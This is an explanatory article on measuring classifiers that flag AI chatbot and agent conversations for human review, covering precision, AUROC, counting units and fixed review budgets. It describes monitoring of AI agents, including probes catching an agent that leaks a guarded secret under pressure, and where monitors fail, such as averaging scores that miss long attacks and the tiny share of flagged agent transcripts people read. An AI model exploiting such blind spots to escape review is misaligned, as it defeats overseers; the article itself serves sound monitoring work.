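# Measuring classifiers that flag AI conversations for human review

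## What a flagging classifier does and why accuracy figures mislead

Companies that offer AI chatbots and agents to the public monitor how people use them, mostly with software. A classifier here is a program that takes in text, such as a user's conversation with a chatbot, and scores how likely it is to contain a particular kind of harm, for example help with building a weapon or preparations for fraud. Many of these classifiers are themselves language models. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes specially prompted or trained versions of the company's own model, Claude, that have to process trillions of tokens (word fragments). People can read only a small share of this text, and the classifiers largely determine which share.

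### From a score to a reviewer

Suppose the score is a number between 0 and 1. The company picks a threshold, perhaps 0.8, and flags every conversation that scores at or above it for human review. Each flagged conversation joins a queue until a reviewer reads it and decides whether to do nothing, issue a warning or close the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* mentions trained human reviewers, mental health and behavioral experts for difficult cases, and notifying the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others.

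A conversation below the threshold will probably never reach a reviewer. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* says that, in the company's work against child abuse material, internal experts review content only when a classifier has flagged it. Content can also reach review through user reports, which OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists alongside automated detection. Some companies add a second automatic stage before human review. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes small, fast classifiers that pick out content on topics such as biology and self-harm, and a slower reasoning model that then examines that content. The arithmetic below applies to whichever stage sends its output to human reviewers.

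The same score can also trigger a block. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* gives a warning or a blocked response as the usual consequence of a detection in ChatGPT, and Anthropic's report on the safeguards for its ASL-3 deployment standard lists "Real-time Classifier Guards" and "Offline Monitoring" separately. A wrong block immediately denies a user an answer but takes no staff time, so the company can tolerate as many as its customers will put up with. Wrong flags don't affect the user at first, but they are limited by reviewers' time, since each takes minutes to review. Flagging after the fact lets the classifier score the whole conversation, though the harm may already be done.

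Reviewers' time therefore sets a review budget, the number of flags or hours of reading they can handle in a period. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of the team. A language model judged each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In the first batch of 10,000, one positive judgement out of four was enough for a flag. The product's own safety classifier had already caught 300 of the 576 flagged conversations; clinicians read the other 276 and confirmed 45. They could not keep up with that many false flags, so the team required three positive judgements out of four for the next 10,000. Clinicians then read 68 conversations and confirmed 35.

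### Four outcomes, and the rates that come from them

Take an invented service that handles 100,000 conversations a week. Of these, 100 are harmful (several may belong to one and the same scheme) and 99,900 are harmless. Its reviewers can read 200 conversations a week. A developer offers the service a classifier that flags 90 of every 100 harmful conversations and only 1 of every 100 harmless ones, which sounds excellent. Call it the loose classifier. A week of its work looks like this:

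| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 999 (false positives) | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 98,901 (true negatives) | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Every conversation falls into one of the four inner cells. A true positive is a harmful conversation that the classifier flags, a false positive is a harmless one that it flags, a false negative is a harmful one that it does not flag, and a true negative is a harmless one that it does not flag. The usual rates are ratios of the counts in these cells, and most confusion about them comes from forgetting which conversations the denominator includes.

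- Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of true harms that the classifier flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless units that it flags: 999 of 99,900, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be harmful: 90 of 1,089, or 8%.
- Prevalence is the share of all units that are harmful: 100 of 100,000, or 0.1%. It describes the traffic and has nothing to do with the classifier.

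The loose classifier raises 1,089 flags, more than five times the 200 that reviewers can read, and about eleven of every twelve are wrong. If the reviewers picked 200 flags at random, they would find about 17 of the week's 100 harmful conversations, even though the developer's 90% figure was correct.

### Why rare harms make for wrong flags

The low precision follows from three numbers. Write $s$ for sensitivity, $f$ for the false-positive rate and $\pi$ for prevalence. Out of $N$ conversations, $N\pi$ are harmful and the classifier flags $N\pi s$ of them; $N(1-\pi)$ are harmless and it flags $N(1-\pi)f$ of those. Precision is the first group of flags divided by all flags, and $N$ cancels:

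$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The loose classifier's precision is $0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999)$, or 8.3%. The false-positive rate is small, but it applies to 999 times as many conversations as the sensitivity does.

Dividing right flags by wrong flags gives a form that is easier to reason with:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{s}{f} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

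The likelihood ratio, $s/f$, is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a harmful conversation than a harmless one. For the loose classifier, it is 90. For half of its flags to be right, the ratio would have to be 999, which at 90% sensitivity means a false-positive rate of 0.09% instead of 1%.

Epidemiologists have long known this relationship. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) applies it to the tools that US courts use to predict who will commit violence if released before trial. His "99-to-1 rule" states that at a prevalence of 1%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to be right half the time. One such tool, COMPAS, had a ratio of 4.3 in data from a Florida county where 17.3% of defendants went on to commit a violent offence, broadly defined. Its "high risk" label was right 47% of the time. At a prevalence of 3%, which is closer to the usual rates of violent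 re-arrest before trial, a label with the same ratio would be right 12% of the time. Pollanen also shows that recalibrating the scores, so that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance, would not raise the likelihood ratio, because the same cases stay above each corresponding threshold.

The audit of Ash shows how much a classifier's precision can depend on how common harm is in the traffic. Clinicians read a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations without knowing how the model had classified them and found suicide or self-harm content in 6, a prevalence of 1%. At the stricter threshold the model had flagged all 6, along with 5 of the 594 others, so its precision was 6 out of 11, or 55%. With only six cases, the estimate of sensitivity is uncertain (Stamatis and colleagues put the lower end of their interval at 54%). If the same rates held on the invented service, where harm is one tenth as common,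 the model would raise about 940 flags a week, of which 100 would be right. The same model's precision would fall from 55% to 11%.

### A classifier that fits the budget

The service could instead use a different classifier, A, with a threshold at which it raises exactly 200 flags a week. Of the flagged conversations, 60 are harmful and 140 are harmless. A's sensitivity is 60%, its precision is 30%, and its false-positive rate is 140 out of 99,900 harmless conversations, or 0.14%. An operating point consists of a threshold and the sensitivity and number of flags it produces, so this is A's operating point at the service's budget.

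With 200 flags and 100 harmful conversations, no classifier could exceed 50% precision, so A's 30% is better than it may look. A's likelihood ratio is about 428, nearly five times the loose classifier's. A misses 40 harmful conversations a week, compared with the loose classifier's 10, in exchange for a queue that people can finish. The loose classifier might do as well as A, or better, at a stricter threshold. Its 90% detection rate and 1% false positive rate don't show whether it would, because they apply to a threshold the service cannot use.

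Developers rarely report an operating point at anybody's budget. They report accuracy, F1 or AUROC, and all three can favour the wrong classifier.

### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of all conversations that the classifier sorts correctly, harmful and harmless together. With so few harmful ones, it mostly measures how seldom the classifier flags anything. F1 combines precision and sensitivity in one number, their harmonic mean, which works out as twice the true positives divided by twice the true positives plus all errors. It ignores true negatives, so it avoids accuracy's defect. But researchers often compute it on a balanced test set, with as many harmful cases as harmless ones, and the choice of test set can reverse a ranking:

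| | Flags a week | Harmful conversations flagged | Accuracy | F1, balanced test set | F1, the service's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags at all | 0 | 0 | 99.90% | 0 | 0 |
| Loose classifier | 1,089 | 90 | 98.99% | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Classifier A | 200 | 60 | 99.82% | 0.75 | 0.40 |

A program that never flags anything has the best accuracy of the three. On a balanced set, the loose classifier comfortably beats A because it raises only about 10 false flags on 1,000 harmless test cases. At the same rate, it raises 999 on the real traffic. A has the higher F1 at the true prevalence, but F1 doesn't account for how many flags reviewers can read.

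Medical imaging has the same problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in computer-aided detection of early oesophageal cancer. One team's model had an accuracy of 97.25% on its own validation images. About one in twenty of those images showed disease, so a model that called every image healthy would have scored about 95%. When the team lowered the threshold to catch 90% of the disease, precision was 8.9%. Jaspers and colleagues also warn against balanced accuracy, which averages sensitivity with the share of harmless cases left unflagged. Balanced accuracy would be 94.5% for the loose classifier and 80% for A.

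A recent study of text moderation shows how F1 can mislead. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms on platforms with young users. (A firm that the vendor had engaged for the purpose paid for the study.) On English test sets split about evenly between harmful and harmless messages, F1 ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 across six categories. Tuzhykov then calculated precision at a prevalence of 1%, using the pessimistic end of each margin of error, and got between 8% and 20%. The observed rates gave a precision of 18% to 36% in three categories. The other three had no false flags, but each was tested on fewer than 120 harmless messages. In the weakest category, social engineering, the service flagged 92.5% of harmful messages and 4.3% of harmless ones. At the invented service's prevalence of 0.1%, those rates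 would mean about 4,300 false flags a week and a precision of 2%. The false-flag rate should be lower on ordinary traffic, since the test's harmless messages deliberately resembled harmful ones. Tuzhykov traces the general problem to computer security, where Stefan Axelsson described it for intrusion detection in 2000.

### AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, is a more credible measure than accuracy because it does not depend on any one threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold is lowered from the highest score to the lowest. It starts at the bottom left, where the classifier flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking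 gives 1.

Each axis of the ROC curve is a share within one class, so AUROC does not change when harm becomes rarer. This makes it convenient for comparing models across test sets but useless for predicting precision. In a rough illustration by Pollanen, an AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to a precision of about 70% when half of all cases are positive and about 10% when 3% are.

The other defect, which matters more under a budget, is that AUROC averages sensitivity over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100% with equal weight. At the invented service, 200 false flags, or 0.2% of the harmless conversations, would fill the budget on their own. The other 99.8% of the range comes from thresholds that nobody there will use.

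A classifier with a higher AUROC can lead reviewers to fewer harmful conversations. If a classifier gives its 200 highest scores to harmless conversations and the next 100 to the harmful ones, its AUROC is 0.998, but reviewers who read its top 200 find nothing. If another puts 60 harmful conversations at the top and scatters the other 40 at random through the rest, its AUROC is only 0.80, but reviewers find 60, as many as with A. Real classifiers are less extreme, but they can also combine a high AUROC with low precision. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.879 and a precision of 7.6% when 2% of cases were attacks.

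Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity and so changes with prevalence. This area still summarises many thresholds at once, and Jaspers and colleagues say that neither area alone reflects the burden of false alarms. Their contest therefore also scored precision at a single threshold, the one that gives 90% sensitivity.

A classifier that ranks every harmful message above every harmless one can still miss harmful messages, depending on where the threshold for flagging is set. In the gambling category of Tuzhykov's test, the risk scores separated harmful from harmless messages completely, for an AUROC of 1.000, but the rule that turned results into recommended actions let 14.4% of the harmful messages through.

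## Choosing the unit that flags and false alarms are counted on

So far, every figure for the invented service has been based on conversations. The same classifier could instead score single messages, the tool calls of an AI agent (its requests to run a program, read a file or send an email), an agent's whole run from instruction to finished task, or everything an account does in a week. The choice matters because a developer can truthfully report a false-positive rate of 5% on one unit when the rate on another is 60%.

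### What the reviewer opens and what happens next

The unit should depend on what a reviewer opens when a flag arrives and what the company does afterwards. Suppose five messages in one conversation score above the threshold. If a reviewer opens the conversation once and reads it through, the service should count one flag. If the queue lists the five messages separately, it should count five. The invented service's budget of 200 means 200 conversations opened, so the conversation is its natural unit, even though several flagged conversations may be part of the same harm.

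Reviewers can rarely judge a message alone. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) notes that the same line can be innocent or part of grooming, depending on the context. The study therefore divided the chat into 38,856 blocks of 50 lines, which were long enough to keep the context and short enough for people and language models to read. Fixed-length blocks also give every unit about the same number of chances for a false alarm, but a harm that spans two blocks gets split. OpenAI similarly looks beyond single messages for signs of self-harm and harm to others, which it says can be subtle and scattered across an otherwise ordinary conversation.

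The action a flag triggers matters because it determines who is affected by a mistake. Wrongly blocking a reply loses the user one answer, while wrongly halting an agent can lose the whole task. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, says that if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, the rate per call gives the workload, but if any flag stops the agent, what matters is whether a run gets at least one flag. Other work on monitoring also counts false alarms over the whole run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the probability of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence, and *E-valuator* (2025) controls the false-alarm rate over an agent's whole trajectory.

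The two considerations sometimes favor different units, as when a reviewer opens a conversation and then closes the account. The service then needs a false-alarm rate per conversation to plan the reviewers' work, and another per account to know how many innocent users come under suspicion. The per-account rate also needs a time period, because the longer an account stays open, the more chances there are for a false alarm.

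### One phenomenon, two rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how often signs of distress appear in ChatGPT, counted both by user and by message:

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
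| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

The rates per user are higher because one marked message is enough to count the user, while most of that user's other messages are about something else. If both rates cover the same week, their ratio equals the average number of messages per user divided by the average number of marked messages per affected user. For example, the ratio would be 7 if users averaged 70 messages a week and affected users averaged 10 marked messages. The ratios are rough because OpenAI rounds the rates to a hundredth of a percent.

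The two figures in the middle row also use different definitions. The user figure covers explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure covers explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The message definition is broader, so the ratio under a single definition would probably be higher than 3.

Which rate to use depends on the purpose. The user rate is closer to the number of people who may need help, and the message rate shows the developer of a message classifier how rare its targets are. But the precision formula works only if prevalence, sensitivity and the false-positive rate all refer to the same unit. Suppose every conversation on the invented service has ten messages and each harmful conversation contains one harmful message. Prevalence is then 0.1% of conversations but 0.01% of messages. For half of all flags to be right, a conversation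 classifier needs a likelihood ratio of 999 and a message classifier needs 9,999.

### How false alarms compound

Take a harmless conversation of $n$ messages, and let $p$ be the probability that the classifier wrongly flags any given one. The conversation escapes a flag only if all $n$ messages do. If the errors are independent, that happens with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$\text{probability of at least one false flag} = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

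The independence assumption is often poor, but even without it, the probability of at least one flag lies between $p$ and $np$ (or 1, if $np$ is larger). It is at least $p$ because the first message alone has that probability of being flagged, and at most $np$ because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. The probability equals $p$ when the classifier flags either every message in a conversation or none, and $np$ when it never flags two messages in the same conversation.

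At $p = 5\%$ the range widens quickly. The column for independent errors comes from Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a study of when alarms on AI agents are fit for use:

| Chances for an alarm ($n$) | Lowest possible rate per unit | Rate if errors are independent | Highest possible rate per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 40.1% | 50% |
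| 20 | 5% | 64.2% | 100% |

The loose classifier in the previous section wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, or 999 a week. If its developer had measured that 1% on messages instead, and each conversation had ten messages, the classifier would wrongly flag between 999 and 9,990 conversations a week, or about 9,550 if the errors were independent. To stay at 140 false flags a week, classifier A could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 7,100, again assuming independent errors.

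The same arithmetic applies when moving from conversations to accounts. If the errors are independent, an innocent user who holds 20 conversations a week has a 2.8% chance of at least one false flag from A in a given week, and a 77% chance over a year of 1,040 conversations. Closing accounts on a single unreviewed flag would therefore be indefensible even with a false-positive rate of 0.14%.

### Why correlated errors lower the figure

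Errors within a conversation usually share a cause. A security engineer who asks about malware in the first message will probably ask about it again in the second, and a classifier that misreads the first question is likely to misread the next. If a tenth of harmless conversations concern such a subject, and the classifier flags half their messages at random but none in other harmless conversations, the false alarm rate per message is 5%, as in the table. With ten messages in each conversation, nearly all of the conversations on that subject get a flag, so the rate per conversation is about 10%, instead of the 40.1% that independent errors would give.

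The number of wrong flags is the same in both cases, an average of half a flag per conversation, but here they pile up in fewer places. In general, for conversations of equal length,

$$\text{share of conversations flagged} = \frac{np}{\text{average number of flags in a flagged conversation}}.$$

A flagged conversation of ten messages has 1.25 flags on average if errors are independent, and about 5 if they cluster on the awkward subject. Reviewers who open whole conversations therefore have three quarters less work in the second case. But all the remaining false alarms affect the same kind of user, which a company might reasonably consider worse.

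Testing more messages will not show which case applies. A million separate harmless messages could establish very precisely that $p$ is 5%, but rates per conversation of 10% and 40% would still fit that result equally well. Gao calls this an identification error, meaning that the data lack the information needed, however many rows there are. Here, the missing information is which messages belong together. If the developer keeps the conversation's identifier with each score, it can count the harmless conversations with at least one flag. The test conversations should be as long as those on the service, and the margin of error will depend on the number of conversations as well as the number of messages.

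### From message scores to a conversation score

A classifier that scores messages needs a rule for combining those scores into one score per conversation. The obvious rules are to take the maximum, the mean or the number of messages above a threshold, and conversation length affects each differently. In the next table, the classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, each independently. The last column instead shows a harmful conversation in which one message scores 0.9 and the others score 0.1.

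| Messages | Harmless conversations flagged by the maximum (one message over the threshold) | Harmless conversations flagged by a count of two or more | Mean score of the harmful conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 2.3% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 8.6% | 0.18 |
| 20 | 64.2% | 26.4% | 0.14 |

Flagging a conversation on its maximum message score is the same as flagging it if any message is flagged, so false alarms become more likely as the conversation gets longer. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used this rule for many of their classifiers of emotional cues in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, and warned that it biases long conversations towards false positives. Using the mean score can miss a single harmful message, because the ordinary messages pull the average down. Requiring two or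 more flagged messages delays the growth in false alarms but doesn't prevent it, and it catches a conversation with one harmful message only if the classifier also wrongly flags a harmless one.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran into both faults in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They used probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and combined scores over tokens instead of messages. They set the thresholds on short prompts and then tried prompts of up to about a million tokens. A probe that took the mean missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. One that took maxima missed none of the long attacks, but it flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts, against 1.1% of harmless short ones. The gap isn't purely an effect of length, because the two probes differed in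 more than the rule for combining scores, and some other probes based on maxima did far better. The probe that the team selected for further work averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. On long prompts, it missed 3.0% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless inputs.

A mean also fails when suspicion builds up through repetition. In *Peak + Accumulation*, Corll (2026) notes that if every message scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however many messages there are, and never reaches a threshold of 0.7. He instead takes the highest message score and adds 0.45 times the share of messages that match any suspicious pattern, plus bonuses for signs such as several kinds of pattern or rising scores. Four messages at 0.5 then give 0.95. The rule flagged 534 of 588 attacks (91%) and 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations. Nearly all the attacks were assembled from phrases in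 a public dataset, so this result is weak evidence about real attackers. The rule caught none of the attacks in two other datasets, where the attacks avoid suspicious phrasing. Harmless messages also still dilute the score because part of it is a share, and 15 of the 54 misses were attacks that opened innocently.

Another approach is to correct for length directly. For a conversation with $N$ scored messages, $m$ of them flagged, Phang and colleagues calculate the chance that a random sample of $K$ messages would include at least one flag:

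$$\text{adjusted score} = 1-\frac{\binom{N-m}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}}.$$

With $K = 10$, one flag among 10 messages gives a score of 1, one among 40 gives 0.25, and four among 40 give 0.70. Conversations shorter than $K$ score 1 if they contain a flag and 0 if not. When the team applied the adjustment, the heaviest users scored relatively lower, but the overall pattern across light and heavy users stayed similar. The adjustment suits comparisons between groups of users, but it is a poor way to choose which conversations people read, because a request for help with a weapon is just as serious in a long conversation as in a short one.

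The right rule therefore depends on the harm. If a single message can do all the harm, the maximum score is the sensible choice, with a threshold set on whole conversations of realistic length. An average may be enough when the harm comes from a sustained pattern. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scored chatbots' conduct in mental-health conversations and found that the average score of the separate exchanges closely tracked the score of the full conversation. But scoring exchanges separately misses how earlier exchanges change the meaning of later ones.

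Conversation length can also make a rule look better than it is. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that in 1,800 test sessions from a benchmark called CoSafe, every harmful session had three turns and every harmless one had a single turn. Counting turns separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, so any score that rises with length would have done very well there even if it didn't detect harm. The paper recommends reporting turn count as a baseline, which takes almost no effort.

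### The same alarms counted per call and per run

Raghav's experiment shows how much the choice of unit can change the results for a single detector. An AI agent was given a secret, such as a password-like token for deploying software, and told not to share it. A second agent pressed for the secret for up to 20 rounds. Just before each of the first agent's calls to its language model, a probe estimated whether that call would leak the secret. In the test runs with Qwen3-32B, the agent leaked the secret in 38 runs and kept it in 51.

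Raghav reports that the probe caught 82% of leaking calls at a threshold set to flag 5% of calls in ordinary runs, where nobody asked for the secret. A stricter threshold, meant to flag only about one refusing run in twenty, caught 26% of leaking runs. Those two percentages differ in both threshold and unit, so the full counts are needed to separate the effects:

| | Per-call threshold | Stricter per-run threshold |
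|---|---|---|
| Leaking calls flagged | 31 of 38 (82%) | 8 of 38 (21%) |
| Leaking runs flagged | 33 of 38 (87%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| Calls flagged in refusing runs | 77 of 1,407 (5.5%) | 2 of 1,407 (0.1%) |
| Refusing runs flagged | 30 of 51 (59%) | 2 of 51 (4%) |

Both denominators of 38 refer to the same cases, because scoring stopped at the first leak and each leaking run therefore contains one leaking call. A run also counts as caught if the probe flagged an earlier call, which adds two cases at either threshold. The drop from 82% to 26% therefore comes almost entirely from the stricter threshold. The stricter threshold was needed because the first one produced too many false alarms, flagging 5.5% of calls in refusing runs but at least one call in 59% of those runs. Even the 26% is probably optimistic, because Raghav chose the stricter threshold using the test runs. A threshold chosen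 on the training runs flagged 29% of refusing test runs.

The refusing runs had a median of 23 scored calls. If each call had an independent 5% chance of error, 69% of runs that long would have at least one error. Raghav attributes the lower observed figure to flags clustering in the same runs. That is plausible, but the gap is about five runs out of 51, and chance or differences in run length could explain some of it. The ordinary runs show no such clustering. Their 16 flags on 433 calls were spread over 12 of 19 runs, slightly more runs than independence would predict.

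A larger unit can also make a weak detector look sensitive. Raghav set Jev, a commercial model that read the text of the same calls without special training, to flag no more calls in refusing runs than the probe did. At that setting, Jev flagged 10 of the 38 leaking calls. When flags were counted by run, it caught 28 of the 38 leaking runs, or 74%. But it also flagged 31 of the 51 refusing runs, or 61%, so a flag from Jev was only weak evidence that a run would end in a leak.

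The probe's looser threshold may still be usable for a company that sends flags to reviewers. At that threshold, the probe flagged 129 calls across the leaking and refusing runs, of which 31 were leaks, a precision of 24%. Those calls came from 63 runs, 33 of which ended in a leak. If reviewers open whole runs instead of single calls, they have about half as many items to look at, and the precision is 52%.

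## Measuring sensitivity at a fixed number of flags

Once a service has chosen its unit, it can measure a classifier by the harms that reviewers would find if they worked down the ranking until their time ran out. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score every unit from a period, such as a week's conversations.
2. Sort the units from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Take the top $k$, where $k$ is the number that reviewers can read.
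4. Count the harmful units among those $k$ and divide by all the harmful units of the period.

Let $y_i$ be 1 if the unit in place $i$ of the ranking is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let $H$ be the number of harmful units in the whole period. Then

$$\text{sensitivity at } k = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i, \qquad \text{precision at } k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i.$$

For classifier A, which puts 60 harmful conversations among its top 200, these come to the 60% and 30% already given.

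This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so recalibrating them doesn't change it. Fixing $k$ also stops a classifier from looking better just because it flags more. The loose classifier raised 1,089 flags, and reviewers who picked 200 of them at random found about 17 harmful conversations. Suppose they instead review the 200 flags with the highest scores, and these contain 57 harmful conversations. The loose classifier then does only slightly worse than A, so most of its earlier shortfall came from picking flags at random.

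The fourth step requires $H$, which includes harms that nobody has read. $H$ is known for a labelled test set, but on live traffic the service has to estimate it from a sample.

### Flags per 1,000 units

A budget of 200 is generous for a small service and tiny for a large one, so it helps to divide by the volume. The invented service can read 2 conversations per 1,000. Its harmful conversations number 1 per 1,000, and the two rates are linked:

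$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{precision} \times \frac{\text{flags per 1,000}}{\text{harms per 1,000}}.$$

For A, that is 0.30 × 2 / 1, or 0.60.

Real budgets can be much smaller. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) combines figures that Anthropic has published about monitoring its internal AI agents. On the company's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag one to two transcripts per 1,000, or roughly 100,000 a week. Software filters and summarises the flags, and people then read about 50 of the flagged transcripts. These figures imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read 0.0005 to 0.001 per 1,000. At that rate, the invented service's reviewers would read one conversation every 10 to 20 weeks. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reporting that its internal coding runs went to review at a rate of 0.01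 to 0.1 per 1,000.

Anthropic's monitors thus flag about 2,000 times as many conversations as its human readers review. Sensitivity at one or two flags per 1,000 would measure the share of harms that reach the filtering stage. That would be an upper limit, possibly a very loose one, on the share that a person sees.

### The ceiling and the chance level

Fifty flags cannot catch more than 50 of 100 harmful conversations, however good the classifier. In general, sensitivity at $k$ cannot exceed $k/H$ when $k$ is smaller than $H$, and precision cannot exceed $H/k$ when $k$ is larger. At the other extreme, reviewers who read $k$ of $N$ units at random will on average find a share $k/N$ of the harms. The next table gives both limits for the invented service, along with results for the two classifiers at several budgets:

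| Flags read | Flags per 1,000 | Most harms any classifier could find | Average found by random reading | Found by A | Found by the loose classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.05 | 32 | 20 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 46 | 36 |
| 200 | 2 | 100 | 0.2 | 60 | 57 |
| 400 | 4 | 100 | 0.4 | 65 | 76 |
| 1,089 | 10.9 | 100 | 1.1 | 72 | 90 |

At 200 flags, A finds 300 times as many harms as reading 200 random conversations would. This factor equals its precision, 30%, divided by the prevalence, 0.1%.

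A very good classifier can have low sensitivity when there are many more cases to catch than flags allowed. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) tested ways of picking out wrong answers for review, using three open language models' answers to mathematics problems. In one setting, Llama 3.1 8B got 2,208 of 4,466 answers wrong (49.4%). Reviewing 5% of the answers means reading 223, so no method could catch more than 10.1% of the errors. The better of the two methods caught 10.1%, so practically every answer it selected was wrong.

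Dividing sensitivity by its ceiling adds no new information. When $k$ is smaller than $H$, the result is precision at $k$, and when $k$ is larger, the ceiling is 100%, so the result is just sensitivity. It is enough to report sensitivity and precision along with $k$ and $H$.

A fixed number of flags also limits precision when it exceeds the number of true cases. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* gives an example with simulated card payments, in which investigators check 100 alerts a day by contacting cardholders. On the first test day, 26 of the top 100 payments were fraudulent. This 26% precision is better than it looks because the day had only 55 fraudulent payments. The highest possible precision was therefore 55%, and the model found nearly half of the frauds.

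### Total flags, false flags and false-positive rate

A "budget of 200" might mean 200 flags in total, or 200 false flags plus any number of correct ones. A budget can also limit the false-positive rate, say to 0.2% of harmless units. Reviewers' time limits the total number of flags, because a correct flag takes at least as long to read as a false one, and often longer. But researchers often fix the number of false flags or the false-positive rate instead, because they can set either using harmless data alone.

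With $s$ for sensitivity, $f$ for the false-positive rate, $\pi$ for prevalence and $N$ for the number of units, the conversions are

$$\text{false flags} = f(1-\pi)N, \qquad \text{total flags} = f(1-\pi)N + s\pi N.$$

Classifier A's false-positive rate of 0.14% gives 140 false flags, and its sensitivity of 60% adds 60 correct ones. Converting in the other direction requires the sensitivity:

$$f = \frac{k/N - s\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

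With a total budget of 200 flags, the false-positive rate a classifier can have therefore depends on how many harmful conversations it finds. A classifier that found none could have a rate of up to 0.20%, while one that found all 100 could have a rate of at most 0.10%. On an ROC plot, a limit on the false-positive rate is a vertical line, and a limit on total flags is a line that leans left as sensitivity rises. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, a paper on choosing classifiers when conditions are uncertain, describes the limit on total flags as the problem of a workforce that can process a fixed number of cases.

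Ranking classifiers at a fixed number of false flags can give a different order from ranking them at a fixed total number of flags. With 200 flags in total, A finds 60 harmful conversations and the loose classifier finds 57. Suppose that with 200 false flags, A finds 62 and the loose classifier finds 67. The loose classifier now ranks higher, but it produces 267 flags, a third more than reviewers can read. Limiting the false-positive rate to 0.2% gives the same result, because 0.2% of 99,900 harmless conversations is also about 200.

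The last two budgets can favor different classifiers when traffic changes. If traffic halves and prevalence stays the same, a false-positive rate of 0.2% yields 100 false flags, and neither classifier's sensitivity changes. But a total budget of 200 flags now covers 4 conversations per 1,000 instead of 2. At that rate, A finds 65% of harms and the loose classifier finds 76%, so the service should switch to the loose classifier. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* makes the same point about document searches, where changing the size of the collection may change which classifier is best at a fixed cutoff. None of these reversals can happen if one classifier's ROC curve lies above the other's throughout.

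Conversion is also necessary when a test set contains a larger share of harm than the traffic, as most do. The top 0.2% of a balanced test set would consist almost entirely of harmful cases, so reading them would reveal little about a real queue. The developer should instead lower the threshold step by step, measuring $s$ and $f$ on the test set and using the service's own prevalence to calculate total flags, until the total reaches 2 per 1,000. For A, that happens at a false-positive rate of 0.14%, or 14 false flags on 10,000 harmless test cases. A test set with only 1,000 harmless cases would produce one or two false flags, far too few to set the threshold reliably.

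### Ties at the edge of the queue

Language models that act as classifiers often give whole-number scores, so hundreds of conversations can share the score at which the budget runs out. Suppose a model rates each of the service's conversations from 0 to 10. It gives 160 of them a 9 or 10, and 50 of these are harmful. It gives another 200 an 8, and 20 of these are harmful. Reviewers with a budget of 200 read the first 160 and can then read only 40 of the 200 tied at 8.

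Depending on which 40 they read, they will find between 50 and 70 harmful conversations. The usual solution is to assume a random choice among the tied cases and report the average result. If $c$ harms score above the tie, the tie has $g$ members of which $h$ are harmful, and $j$ places remain, then

$$\text{sensitivity at } k = \frac{1}{H}\left(c + j\,\frac{h}{g}\right).$$

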